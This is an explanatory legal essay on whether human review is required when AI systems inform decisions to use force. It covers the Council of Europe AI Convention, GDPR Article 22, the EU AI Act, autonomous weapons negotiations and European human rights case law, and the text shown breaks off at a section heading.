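# Human review of decisions to use force: procedural safeguards for AI systems that affect human rights

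## What human review is, and which law governs the use of force

Human review of a decision to use force means that a person checks what an AI system has decided or proposed. Armed forces have software that sorts through video, radio signals and other sensor data to mark people, vehicles or buildings as targets. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them on their own. If software identifies a person as a target, must a human check the result before anyone uses force?

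Police and armies follow different rules on the use of force, and people who agree that a human must review decisions to use it often disagree about what the reviewer must examine.

### The safeguard in paragraph 103

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty about AI in general (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union. Article 15(1) requires each party to give people "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. Procedural safeguards are rules about how an authority makes and corrects its decisions, such as a right to be heard or to appeal.

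The idea of human review comes from the Explanatory Report, the commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty; Article 15 itself does not mention it. Under paragraph 103 of the report, where AI systems take or "substantially inform" decisions affecting human rights, the guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", which covers a person's review of the decision, whether "ex ante or ex post".

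Human oversight is the general term for people checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Ex ante review is a human check of a particular decision before it takes effect. Ex post review happens afterwards, and the reviewer has the power to correct the decision, compensate for it or assign responsibility.

In paragraph 103, "should" and "for instance" make review an example of a good safeguard rather than a duty, and the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The "or" is a bigger problem for decisions to use force, because a state could satisfy the sentence by reviewing them only afterwards. Later review is tolerable for a refused welfare benefit, which an official can restore with back pay. After a fatal shooting, an investigator can establish what went wrong, and a court can compensate the family or punish someone, but nobody can reverse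 the decision. The commentary says elsewhere that an effective remedy must be "capable of directly remedying" the situation, and it lists reversibility among the factors to weigh when assessing risk. On that reasoning, lethal decisions look like the clearest case for review in advance, but paragraph 103 does not distinguish them from other decisions.

According to the rest of the paragraph, the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. The people in charge of oversight should have the "necessary competence, training and authority". An officer who sees the software's result but has no power to reject it would lack the necessary authority.

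### In the loop, on the loop, and autonomous weapons

Suppose a drone films a road. Its software compares each vehicle with patterns from earlier footage and flags one white pickup as hostile. What happens next depends on how the armed force has set up the system.

- With a **decision-support system**, the flag appears on an officer's screen and the officer decides whether to attack. The software proposes; the formal decision stays with a person.
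- With a human **in the loop**, the system can have a weapon ready and aimed at the pickup, but nothing happens until a person approves.
- With a human **on the loop**, the system attacks the pickup unless a person stops it.
- An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

These categories overlap. A weapon that nobody is watching is normally an autonomous weapon, and so is one with a human on the loop, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

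The definition of an autonomous weapon follows the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the Group of Governmental Experts in which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Under the draft, a weapon can be autonomous even when a person has set the parameters of the target. If an officer enters "pickups with mounted guns", the weapon still selects the target. Despite the word "lethal", the draft also covers weapons that kill no one, such as one that destroys an empty pickup.

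The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a session a few hours earlier, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the newer definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers built it for. This seems to cover a drone that can attack the pickup unaided, even when its operators have set it to ask permission first.

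The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. Five trucks travelling together are a specific group if the officers planning the attack picked out that formation themselves, while "any pickup matching this pattern" is a class. If the system itself chooses targets within a class, the weapon still meets the definition, but a weapon sent against the five trucks apparently may not.

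The label matters less under paragraph 103, which covers decisions that a system substantially informs as well as decisions that it takes. A police force therefore could not escape the paragraph merely by having an officer press the button, though it could perhaps dispute whether the system "substantially" informed the decision. The same expression appears in the Convention's article on remedies, where the drafters left its meaning to each party.

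### What the human is checking

A person can review at least four different things, and each of them goes by the name of human review or human control.

| What the human reviews | The reviewer's question | In the case of the pickup |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon, before the state adopts it | Would using it break international law, in some or all circumstances? | Lawyers and engineers examine whether the software can tell an armed pickup from a farmer's |
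| The plan for an operation | Where, for how long and against what may the system act? | A commander permits attacks on armed pickups on this road until dusk, three at most |
| The single target | Is this a lawful target now? | An officer studies the footage of the white pickup before the strike |
| The result | What happened, and who is responsible? | Investigators find out who was inside |

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems has four relevant provisions. States should conduct legal reviews when they develop or acquire such weapons. They should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. A human should assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. States must also have internal mechanisms to investigate incidents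 that may involve violations. The provision on human assessment comes closest to covering decisions about individual targets, but it is the vaguest of the four, since a commander could make the assessment once for a whole operation without ever seeing an individual target.

The officer's look at the footage is clearly ex ante review of the decision. The laboratory examination is valuable but does not count, because at that stage nobody has decided anything about this pickup. The commander's approval of the plan is harder to classify, because it depends on how much the order covers. If the order covers one hour on a road that civilians have left, approving the plan comes close to approving each attack. If it covers a province for a month, the commander has approved a policy and knows almost nothing about any one vehicle. Much of the disagreement over human control is about how far approval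 of the plan can stand in for approval of the target.

The reviews also catch different mistakes. Testing before adoption may reveal that the software confuses gun mounts with irrigation pipes, an error an officer could easily miss when the image is blurred and the software reports high confidence. But testing can't reveal that a family has borrowed the pickup on a particular afternoon, which only a review of the individual decision could catch.

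### Two bodies of law

Human rights law protects individuals against the state at all times, and it governs the police. It starts from the right to life. Broadly, police may use force only when it is necessary and only as much as the situation requires, and they may kill only to protect life when nothing less will do. The decision therefore depends on what the person is doing now. A flag reading "hostile" is of little use to a police officer, who needs to know whether someone in the pickup is about to kill or seriously injure somebody, and whether a roadblock, a warning or an arrest would prevent it.

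International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. It applies to wars between states and to conflicts between a state and organised armed groups, or among such groups, and it governs who and what a party may attack. Its central rule is distinction: parties may direct attacks at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An army may as a rule attack an enemy soldier who is asleep and threatens nobody, which no police force could do to a sleeping suspect. Attackers must also take precautions, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. (Both bodies of law use the word "proportionality", for different comparisons. In policing, officers weigh the force against the threat that the person poses. In war, commanders weigh harm to bystanders against military gain.)

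For a soldier, then, the flag on the pickup helps answer one of the relevant questions, whether the vehicle is a military objective. The flag may be wrong, and even if it is correct, the soldier must still consider who else is on the road.

Soldiers who keep order among civilians far from any fighting are doing police work, so human rights standards are the natural standard for judging their conduct, even though they are military personnel. Human rights law also continues to apply during war. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be killed arbitrarily continues during hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict then determines which killings are arbitrary.

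Both bodies of law cover new technology. States in the expert group provisionally agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A person therefore has to be answerable for any checks the law requires.

Some want a ban instead of better review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends that a future treaty prohibit autonomous weapons that states design or use to target humans directly, and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks. A pickup truck is a civilian object that becomes a military objective through its use, so under this proposal an autonomous weapon could not lawfully attack it, however careful the review. States have not adopted the proposal.

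### How far the AI Convention reaches

Article 3(4) of the treaty whose commentary recommends human review entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence", and with them most of the situations in which states use the greatest force. The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work, and they added that other international law still applies.

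Article 3(2) treats national security differently. A party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a critical commentary, calls this clause a "blanket exemption", but that description fits the defence clause better. Under the Explanatory Report, the security exception applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to national security, and dual-use systems stay inside the Convention when their intended use is something else. However, it is tempting to describe a lot of policing as national security, and the article has no test for telling the two apart.

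Ordinary law enforcement stays inside. Paragraph 32 of the Report covers the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crimes, including threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. So the same vehicle-recognition software can have three legal positions:

- An army uses it to find targets at the front. The Convention does not apply.
- A police force uses it to find armed robbers. The Convention applies, and it still applies if a contractor runs the software on the force's behalf.
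- A counter-terrorism unit uses it to find a suspected bomber. This depends on whether national security is at stake, and if it is, on whether the government chooses to apply the Convention.

In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission noted that the EU's AI Act, through which the Union carries out the Convention, likewise exempts AI systems used exclusively for military activities and national security.

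The Convention was also not yet in force in late 2026. It enters into force three to four months after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. As of late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Ukraine, but only one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three member-state ratifications were still missing. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified on 31 October, the Convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Claims that it entered into force in November 2025 are mistaken.

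The treaty could have some influence before then. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles, including oversight and accountability, can guide the development of human rights standards, which are still imprecise on AI. That influence would come through human rights law, which already binds the police.

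## Whether AI and data protection law requires human review

Early drafts of the AI Convention gave people a right to have a human review decisions that an AI system had made or heavily influenced. The drafters dropped that right in 2023, and little of it remains beyond the recommendation in paragraph 103. The European Union's data protection regulation and AI Act contain binding rules on human involvement, but these rules do not cover military operations and are less strict for the police.

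### From a right to a recommendation

In 2020 the Council of Europe's first expert committee on AI, CAHAI, studied whether a treaty was feasible and listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. The committee went further in *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which it adopted in December 2021 and governments took up early the next year. For the public sector it recommended, "as a minimum", a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system had taken or informed. Public authorities would also have had to build adequate review into any process that AI supported, which would have helped people who never learned that they had this right.

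A second committee then negotiated the treaty, and its chair turned the idea into legal text in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Where an AI system "substantially informs or takes" decisions affecting someone's human rights or legal interests, Article 7(2) required the state to ensure that the person knew about the system and had "a right to human review". Article 7(4) added the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead of a machine.

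Even this version would have had little effect on the use of force. Article 4(2) of the draft excluded national defence, and Article 8 let states restrict the right in the interests of national security, public safety or the prevention of crime, which covers most of what armed police do. The right also belonged to the affected person, who presumably had to invoke it, and someone whom the police are about to shoot cannot do that. Paragraph 103 is broader than the right it replaced only in that it expressly mentions review before the decision takes effect.

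Amoroso (2025) reports in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that the right was still in a revised draft of January 2023 but not in the text the committee circulated in July, after its first reading. The July text still offered people the option of dealing with a human, but the drafters had cut that too by December.

In the version that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, Article 15 began "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]". The square brackets marked unsettled wording, and the negotiators had not yet chosen between "review" and "oversight". The clause placed no duty on anyone. The article also still contained the words "substantially informs or takes decisions" in brackets.

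The third reading removed both phrases. Article 15(1) of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the committee finished that March, applies where a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights" and does not mention human review. The drafters moved the old trigger and the mention of review into the Explanatory Report.

Other parts of the organisation objected. During the talks, the Commissioner for Human Rights asked for an explicit safeguard. In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously asked the ministers to restore a reference to human review in Article 15(1). The report behind the Assembly's opinion, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), also proposed deleting the defence exclusion. States could then have restricted the treaty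 only where "necessary" to protect national security or defence, so they would have had to justify leaving out a military system. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without either change.

### Who opposed the right

It is hard to tell which governments wanted the right removed, because the drafting group met in private. Stoyanova reviewed the committee's public papers and found nothing about individual states' positions. Ævarsdóttir followed the negotiations for the Assembly but could attend only the plenary meetings. Some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, reached the plenary with "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

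The United States is usually suspected of having the human oversight requirement removed from the treaty. According to Amoroso, it "reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decision-making". He cites a January 2024 article on the news site Euractiv. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which seems to summarise the same reporting, lists human oversight among the requirements that had disappeared, but does not blame any government for this. The American pressure it describes was over whether the treaty should bind private companies.

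Much of the rest of this account also comes from Euractiv. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report, based on anonymous sources, that the drafting moved behind closed doors at the request of the United States "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*, a critical commentary, cites Euractiv for the claim that the American delegation opposed publishing the zero draft.

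There is one objection on paper, and it is Japan's. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan listed sixteen provisions as "too ambitious" and of doubtful feasibility, among them Articles 7.2 and 7.4. It gave no reasons specific to human review. The compilation contains no comments from the United States. (Microsoft, by contrast, wanted the treaty to do more here: it asked for officials to receive training and to know about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. ALLAI, a civil society group, accepted that defence had to stay outside but proposed a shared commitment against the spread of autonomous weapons. The final treaty has no such commitment.)

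American opposition is plausible, given Euractiv's reporting on the other disputes. But the specific claim about human review is based on one news report, which Amoroso introduces with "according to some sources", so it is not an established fact.

### What paragraph 103 asks for

The threshold in Article 15 is based on how much the system affects people's rights, and the one in paragraph 103 on how much it shapes the decision. Paragraph 101 of the Explanatory Report leaves each state to decide what counts as a significant impact, and each state also decides what "substantially informed" means.

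It can be hard to tell whether a system substantially informs a decision. An official who agrees with the software in 97 cases out of 100 may be relying on it, or may have reached the same view independently from the same file. One way to find out is to hide the software's result in a sample of similar cases. If agreement drops to 70 in 100, the software is changing about a quarter of the decisions, and it would be odd to call that insubstantial. The Convention does not require governments to run such a test or accept its result.

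The paragraph allows review ex ante or ex post. A supervisor on the loop who has ten seconds to cancel an attack falls between the two, because the system has decided but the attack has not happened yet. This is ex ante review if the supervisor examines the decision in those ten seconds, but not if the supervisor is watching forty screens and lets the time run out.

The paragraph's second sentence apparently comes from the EU. Apart from a few words, it matches a recital in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That recital is now recital 73 of the Act. Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves, so the sentence was not binding in the EU text either.

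One of its two parts covers built-in limits, such as a lock that keeps a case open until a named official has signed. Amoroso considers such limits necessary but not enough for oversight, because operators also need powers they can use while the system is running.

The other part concerns the reviewer's "competence, training and authority". Amoroso would require reviewers to have a working knowledge of the system as well as the field, including the system's known failures and how people can manipulate it. Reviewers also need a display that shows what the system relied on and why it suggests a course of action. He points out that the Explanatory Report does not deal with the workplace. Officials who are short of time, or who expect to be punished for wrongly overruling the machine, will tend to approve whatever it proposes. A police force could comply fully with paragraph 103 and still have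 such reviewers.

### Why the paragraph does not bind

Commentaries on treaties can carry legal weight. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the basic rules for interpreting treaties. It requires interpreters to take account of a treaty's "context", which includes instruments that the parties made or accepted in connection with it. Government experts drafted the Explanatory Report, and no state seems to have dissented from it, so at first sight it qualifies as context.

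Because the Report disclaims authority, Amoroso classes it under Article 32 as supplementary material, which interpreters may use when a text is ambiguous. By contrast, when the Council of Europe updated its data protection convention in 2018, the ministers endorsed the explanatory report, so that report counts as part of the context.

Article 15 is vague enough for the Report to be useful in interpreting it, but paragraph 103 of the Report uses only the word "should", so a state may comply with the article in some other way.

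The paragraph's first sentence further limits Article 15 by requiring states only to keep existing safeguards "available and effective" when AI is involved. Under paragraph 13 of the Report, the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. Article 15 therefore protects human review only if the law already provides for it, or if human rights law already implicitly requires it.

### The argument from human rights law

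Amoroso thinks that it does. His argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems make errors that even their developers cannot foresee. They misread context, invent information and can go badly wrong after small deliberate changes to their input. When they inform decisions about people's rights, such errors can violate those rights.
2. People also make mistakes, but different ones. A person understands what the input and the output mean, and a machine, on Amoroso's account, only detects statistical patterns. So a person can catch, "in most cases", failures that the machine cannot notice.
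3. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate activities that foreseeably endanger people's rights. Lawyers call this a positive obligation, since the state must act and not merely refrain from doing harm.
4. An AI system that takes or substantially informs decisions harmful to rights is a source of foreseeable danger, so the state must reduce the risk.
5. No technical safeguard can at present do what human judgement does. Human oversight is therefore part of what the state owes, whether or not the Convention mentions it.

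The third step has solid support. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), for example, the Court held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the risk. It is fair to extend this reasoning to software, though Amoroso cites no judgment in which the Court required human review of an AI system's decision. He also relies on Article 16 of the AI Convention, which requires states to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that harmful effects on human rights "are adequately addressed". His quotation leaves out "seek to ensure", which makes the duty appear stronger than it is.

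Most of the weight falls on the second and fifth steps, that human checks reduce violations and that nothing else can replace them.

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong results than they introduce by overturning correct ones. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 30 of those errors but wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 correct results leaves 39 errors. A reviewer who catches only 5 and overturns the same 19 leaves 64, more than the 50 there would be without review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them. The experiments on reviewers who check targets point to similar difficulties.

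Decisions to use force are a partial exception, because the reviewer can often only refuse. If a reviewer can cancel an attack but cannot add a target, even a bad reviewer is no worse for the people on the target list than no reviewer. But a wrong refusal may leave an armed man free to kill a hostage, whom the state also has a duty to protect. The promise of human oversight can also persuade an authority to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected as unsafe, as Green argues about government software generally. In that case, using the software with human review should be compared with not using it at all, and may well lead to more deaths.

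The claim that nothing can replace human judgement is weaker, partly because it depends on the state of technology when it was made. Amoroso writes "at present" and expects no change in the foreseeable future, but his picture of a machine that only matches patterns fits an image classifier better than the strongest AI models of late 2026. If a second, independent system caught more errors than a tired officer does, an argument based purely on reducing risk would favour that system. One could reply that a human must still decide, because someone has to answer for a death or because it is degrading for a machine to choose whom to kill. Those are serious arguments, but they don't rest on reducing risk.

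The argument also has a legal gap, because it does not establish a general duty to provide human review. When the Strasbourg court imposes a positive obligation, it normally leaves the choice of means to the state, as it did in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides. A government could reduce the danger by banning the system or confining it to tasks where errors do little harm. The argument does establish that a state may not deploy error-prone software that affects people's rights and do nothing about the errors. Human review will often be the best available safeguard, especially where the harm is irreversible and the reviewer has time to examine the decision.

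### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

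Article 22 makes exceptions when full automation is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify that these must include human intervention.

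The regulation therefore covers human review both before and after a decision. To avoid the prohibition, an organisation must involve a human before the decision. If it relies on the contract or consent exception instead, it can decide without a human but must involve one afterwards on request.

The word "solely" could create a loophole if a clerk pressing "confirm" at the end were enough to stop a decision from counting as solely automated. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

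The Court of Justice addressed a different aspect of the problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in outline how its scoring worked but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

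The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to the agency, which did not decide on the loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

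The judgment treats the decision as made when the software produces its result. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human act on the score afterwards, if that human hardly ever departs from it. The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Its ruling concerned contracts, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to public authorities.

The GDPR does not cover the police when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Law Enforcement Directive, a separate law from 2016, does. Its Article 11 also prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. This constrains the automated use of watch lists and travel bans. It offers much less protection against an automated decision to shoot, because a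 national law could authorise the automation and the person would have no time to ask for human intervention.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when organisations may take them. It would also make clear that an organisation can use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The right to human intervention would remain. The change takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, both adopt it.

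The United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, which it kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if there are safeguards, including human intervention, and keeps tighter rules for sensitive data. But it also writes into law the 2018 guidelines' idea that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

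### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns the design of high-risk systems, which include listed uses in policing, migration, benefits, employment and other fields, as well as certain regulated products. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, the same three requirements as in paragraph 103.

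None of these provisions requires anyone to review each decision. A system complies if its overseer can reject a result, even if the overseer never rejects one.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This ex ante review of each result is more than the Convention or the GDPR requires. A false match is most likely to lead an officer to point a gun at the wrong person in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but the two-person rule does not apply in those fields where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

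Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, police who use live facial recognition in public places may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. Article 26 contains a similar rule for searches of recorded footage. One human check is enough to satisfy either rule.

The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes remote biometric identification and software that assesses a person's risk of offending, but a camera that detects a gun in somebody's hand without identifying the person does not obviously fit any entry. If the list does not cover such cameras, Article 14 does not apply to them, even though a false alarm could easily get someone killed.

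The Act's exemption for purely military and national security uses, in Article 2(3), applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system. Recital 24 justifies the exemption on the ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption depends on how the system is used, so if an army lends its recognition software to the police for use at a protest, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

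Most of these duties are not yet in effect. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed earlier that year to delay them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*). According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14, including the two-person check, is also delayed. The Article 5 rule on live facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

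The delay also affects the AI Convention, because the Union implements it through the AI Act. The Union is the only party to have ratified the Convention so far, and it has postponed its main rules on human oversight.

### One score under three texts

Suppose a city's benefits office buys software that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. When a score is above 80, a caseworker looks at the file for two minutes and decides whether to suspend the payments. The caseworker is free to disagree with the software and does so in 3 cases out of 100.

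| Text | Does it apply? | What must the office do? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Convention, Article 15 and paragraph 103 | Yes, once the treaty binds the state, if the state accepts that the score has a significant impact on human rights | Keep existing safeguards effective. Human review is recommended, and the two-minute look might pass |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, since the caseworker draws strongly on the score | Make the human decision a real one, or find a law that authorises automation and protects claimants |
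| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027, because the software helps to decide who keeps a benefit | Use a system that people can oversee, and assign a trained caseworker with power to overrule it |

Under Article 22, the caseworker's 97 per cent agreement rate is evidence that the human involvement may be a formality and the score the real decision. Under Article 14, it is a warning sign of automation bias but not in itself a breach. Under paragraph 103, it suggests that the score substantially informs the decision, which triggers a recommendation that the office can claim it has already followed.

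The police might instead use the software to score how likely the people at an address are to attack officers, with a commander nearly always sending an armed team when the score is above 80. The Law Enforcement Directive would then apply instead of the GDPR. An armed raid plainly has a significant effect on the people inside, so if the courts extend the SCHUFA reasoning to the Directive, the police would need either a real human decision or a law authorising the automation. The AI Act probably covers the score as an assessment of the risk of offending, but a second person would not have to confirm it because there is no biometric match.

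All these rules concern the decision to send the team. The decision to fire comes later, when an officer at the door has perhaps a second to interpret a movement. That officer may never have seen the score and may have heard only that the commander considers the people inside dangerous.

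## Police use of force: why human rights law comes close to requiring a human decision each time

During a raid, an officer may shoot someone only if what that person is doing at that moment justifies it, regardless of the risk score that led to the raid. This rule has three main sources. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds every member of the Council of Europe. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties, forbids states to take life arbitrarily. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) are not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies use them to interpret what the two treaties require of the police.

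### The tests for lethal force

Under Article 2, a killing by the state is lawful only if it results from force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and putting down a riot or insurrection. The second purpose does not let police shoot a fleeing burglar, though it might if read alone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled out such shootings in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), after military police had shot dead two unarmed conscripts who had escaped from detention.

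The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the experts who monitor the Covenant, reaches the same result under Article 6. Police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may kill intentionally only when the threat is to life. An officer may therefore fire at a man who is about to maim but not kill somebody, knowing that the shot could kill him, but may not intend to kill him.

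Suppose that officers find a man holding a knife in his kitchen. Five tests apply:

- Absolute necessity: is he about to attack someone, and must they shoot to prevent it?
- Proportionality: is the harm he threatens grave enough to justify risking his life? Smashing the windows is not.
- Last resort: could they step back, close the door, talk to him or use a Taser?
- Warning: have they identified themselves and told him to drop the knife, and has he had time to do so? They may skip the warning if it would endanger someone or would clearly be pointless.
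- Precaution: did their commanders plan the operation so that officers were unlikely to need their guns, for instance by sending a negotiator?

Commanders have to answer the question of precaution before officers reach the kitchen. The officers can answer the other four questions only once they are there, and the answers may change while they watch.

### McCann v United Kingdom

*McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned soldiers who fired after being given wrong information. In March 1988 the British authorities expected three members of the Provisional IRA to attack a military ceremony in Gibraltar with a car bomb. At a midnight briefing, four soldiers from the SAS, an army special forces unit, heard that the bomb would be a "button job", set off by radio. They also heard that any of the three might be carrying the button and would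 probably press it if challenged.

Later that day one of the suspects fiddled with something in a parked car and walked away. A bomb-disposal adviser looked at the car from the outside, noticed that the aerial was out of place and reported a "suspect car bomb". In the Court's view, this meant little more than that he could not rule a bomb out. The soldiers testified that they heard it as a definite identification. When they confronted the suspects in the street, they saw hand movements that they took for attempts to detonate the bomb, and they shot all three dead, one of them with sixteen bullets. The suspects had no weapons and no detonator on them, and there was no bomb in the car. (They had been planning an attack, and their explosives later turned up in Spain.)

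The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. Force may be justified if the person using it acts on an honest belief held "for good reasons" at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The soldiers' actions therefore did not in themselves violate Article 2.

The court found, by ten votes to nine, that the operation as a whole breached the suspects' right to life (Tan, 1995, *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*). The authorities had let the three suspects cross the border, despite having photographs of them and an arrest team nearby. They had also made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence. For example, the ceremony was still two days away, so the suspects might have come only to look around. The soldiers were trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead, which left no way to correct a mistake. Their commanders had presented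 "a series of working hypotheses" to them as certainties, which made lethal force almost unavoidable.

The government had argued that intelligence is always incomplete and that underestimating the threat could have been catastrophic. The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was judging with hindsight. But the narrow vote no longer matters much, because the Court has since examined the planning of lethal operations in many other cases.

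### When the mistaken information comes from software

The same problem can arise when a network of cameras that detects guns takes the place of the bomb-disposal adviser. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten are armed, software that detects nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand unarmed people will produce about 109 alerts, 100 of them false. An analyst who knows these figures will treat an alert as a one-in-twelve chance of a gun, but that context is lost on an officer who hears "man with a gun" over the radio.

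If that officer shoots somebody who was reaching for a phone, the honest-belief rule may well cover the officer. In *Armani da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), about a man whom London police had mistaken for a suicide bomber, the Court said the main question is whether the officer honestly and genuinely believed that force was necessary. The reasonableness of the belief matters mostly as evidence of whether it was honest, so an officer who trusted the radio will usually meet the test.

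The state's conduct is harder to defend. Under *McCann*, the authorities had to take "the greatest of care in evaluating the information" before they passed it to soldiers who would shoot to kill. The judgment long predates gun-detecting software, so applying it here is an inference, but the reasoning carries over easily. Someone should check the alert if there is time, and the officer should be told how uncertain it is. A police force that had never found out its system's false-alarm rate would have a weak defence. A display that puts a red box marked "armed" around everybody who scores above 80 will overstate the evidence every day, whereas the overstatement in Gibraltar was confined to one operation.

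A check is also useless if its result does not reach the police who respond. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a sixteen-year-old who had been holding a bag of Doritos. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy.

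### Why police can rarely authorise force in advance

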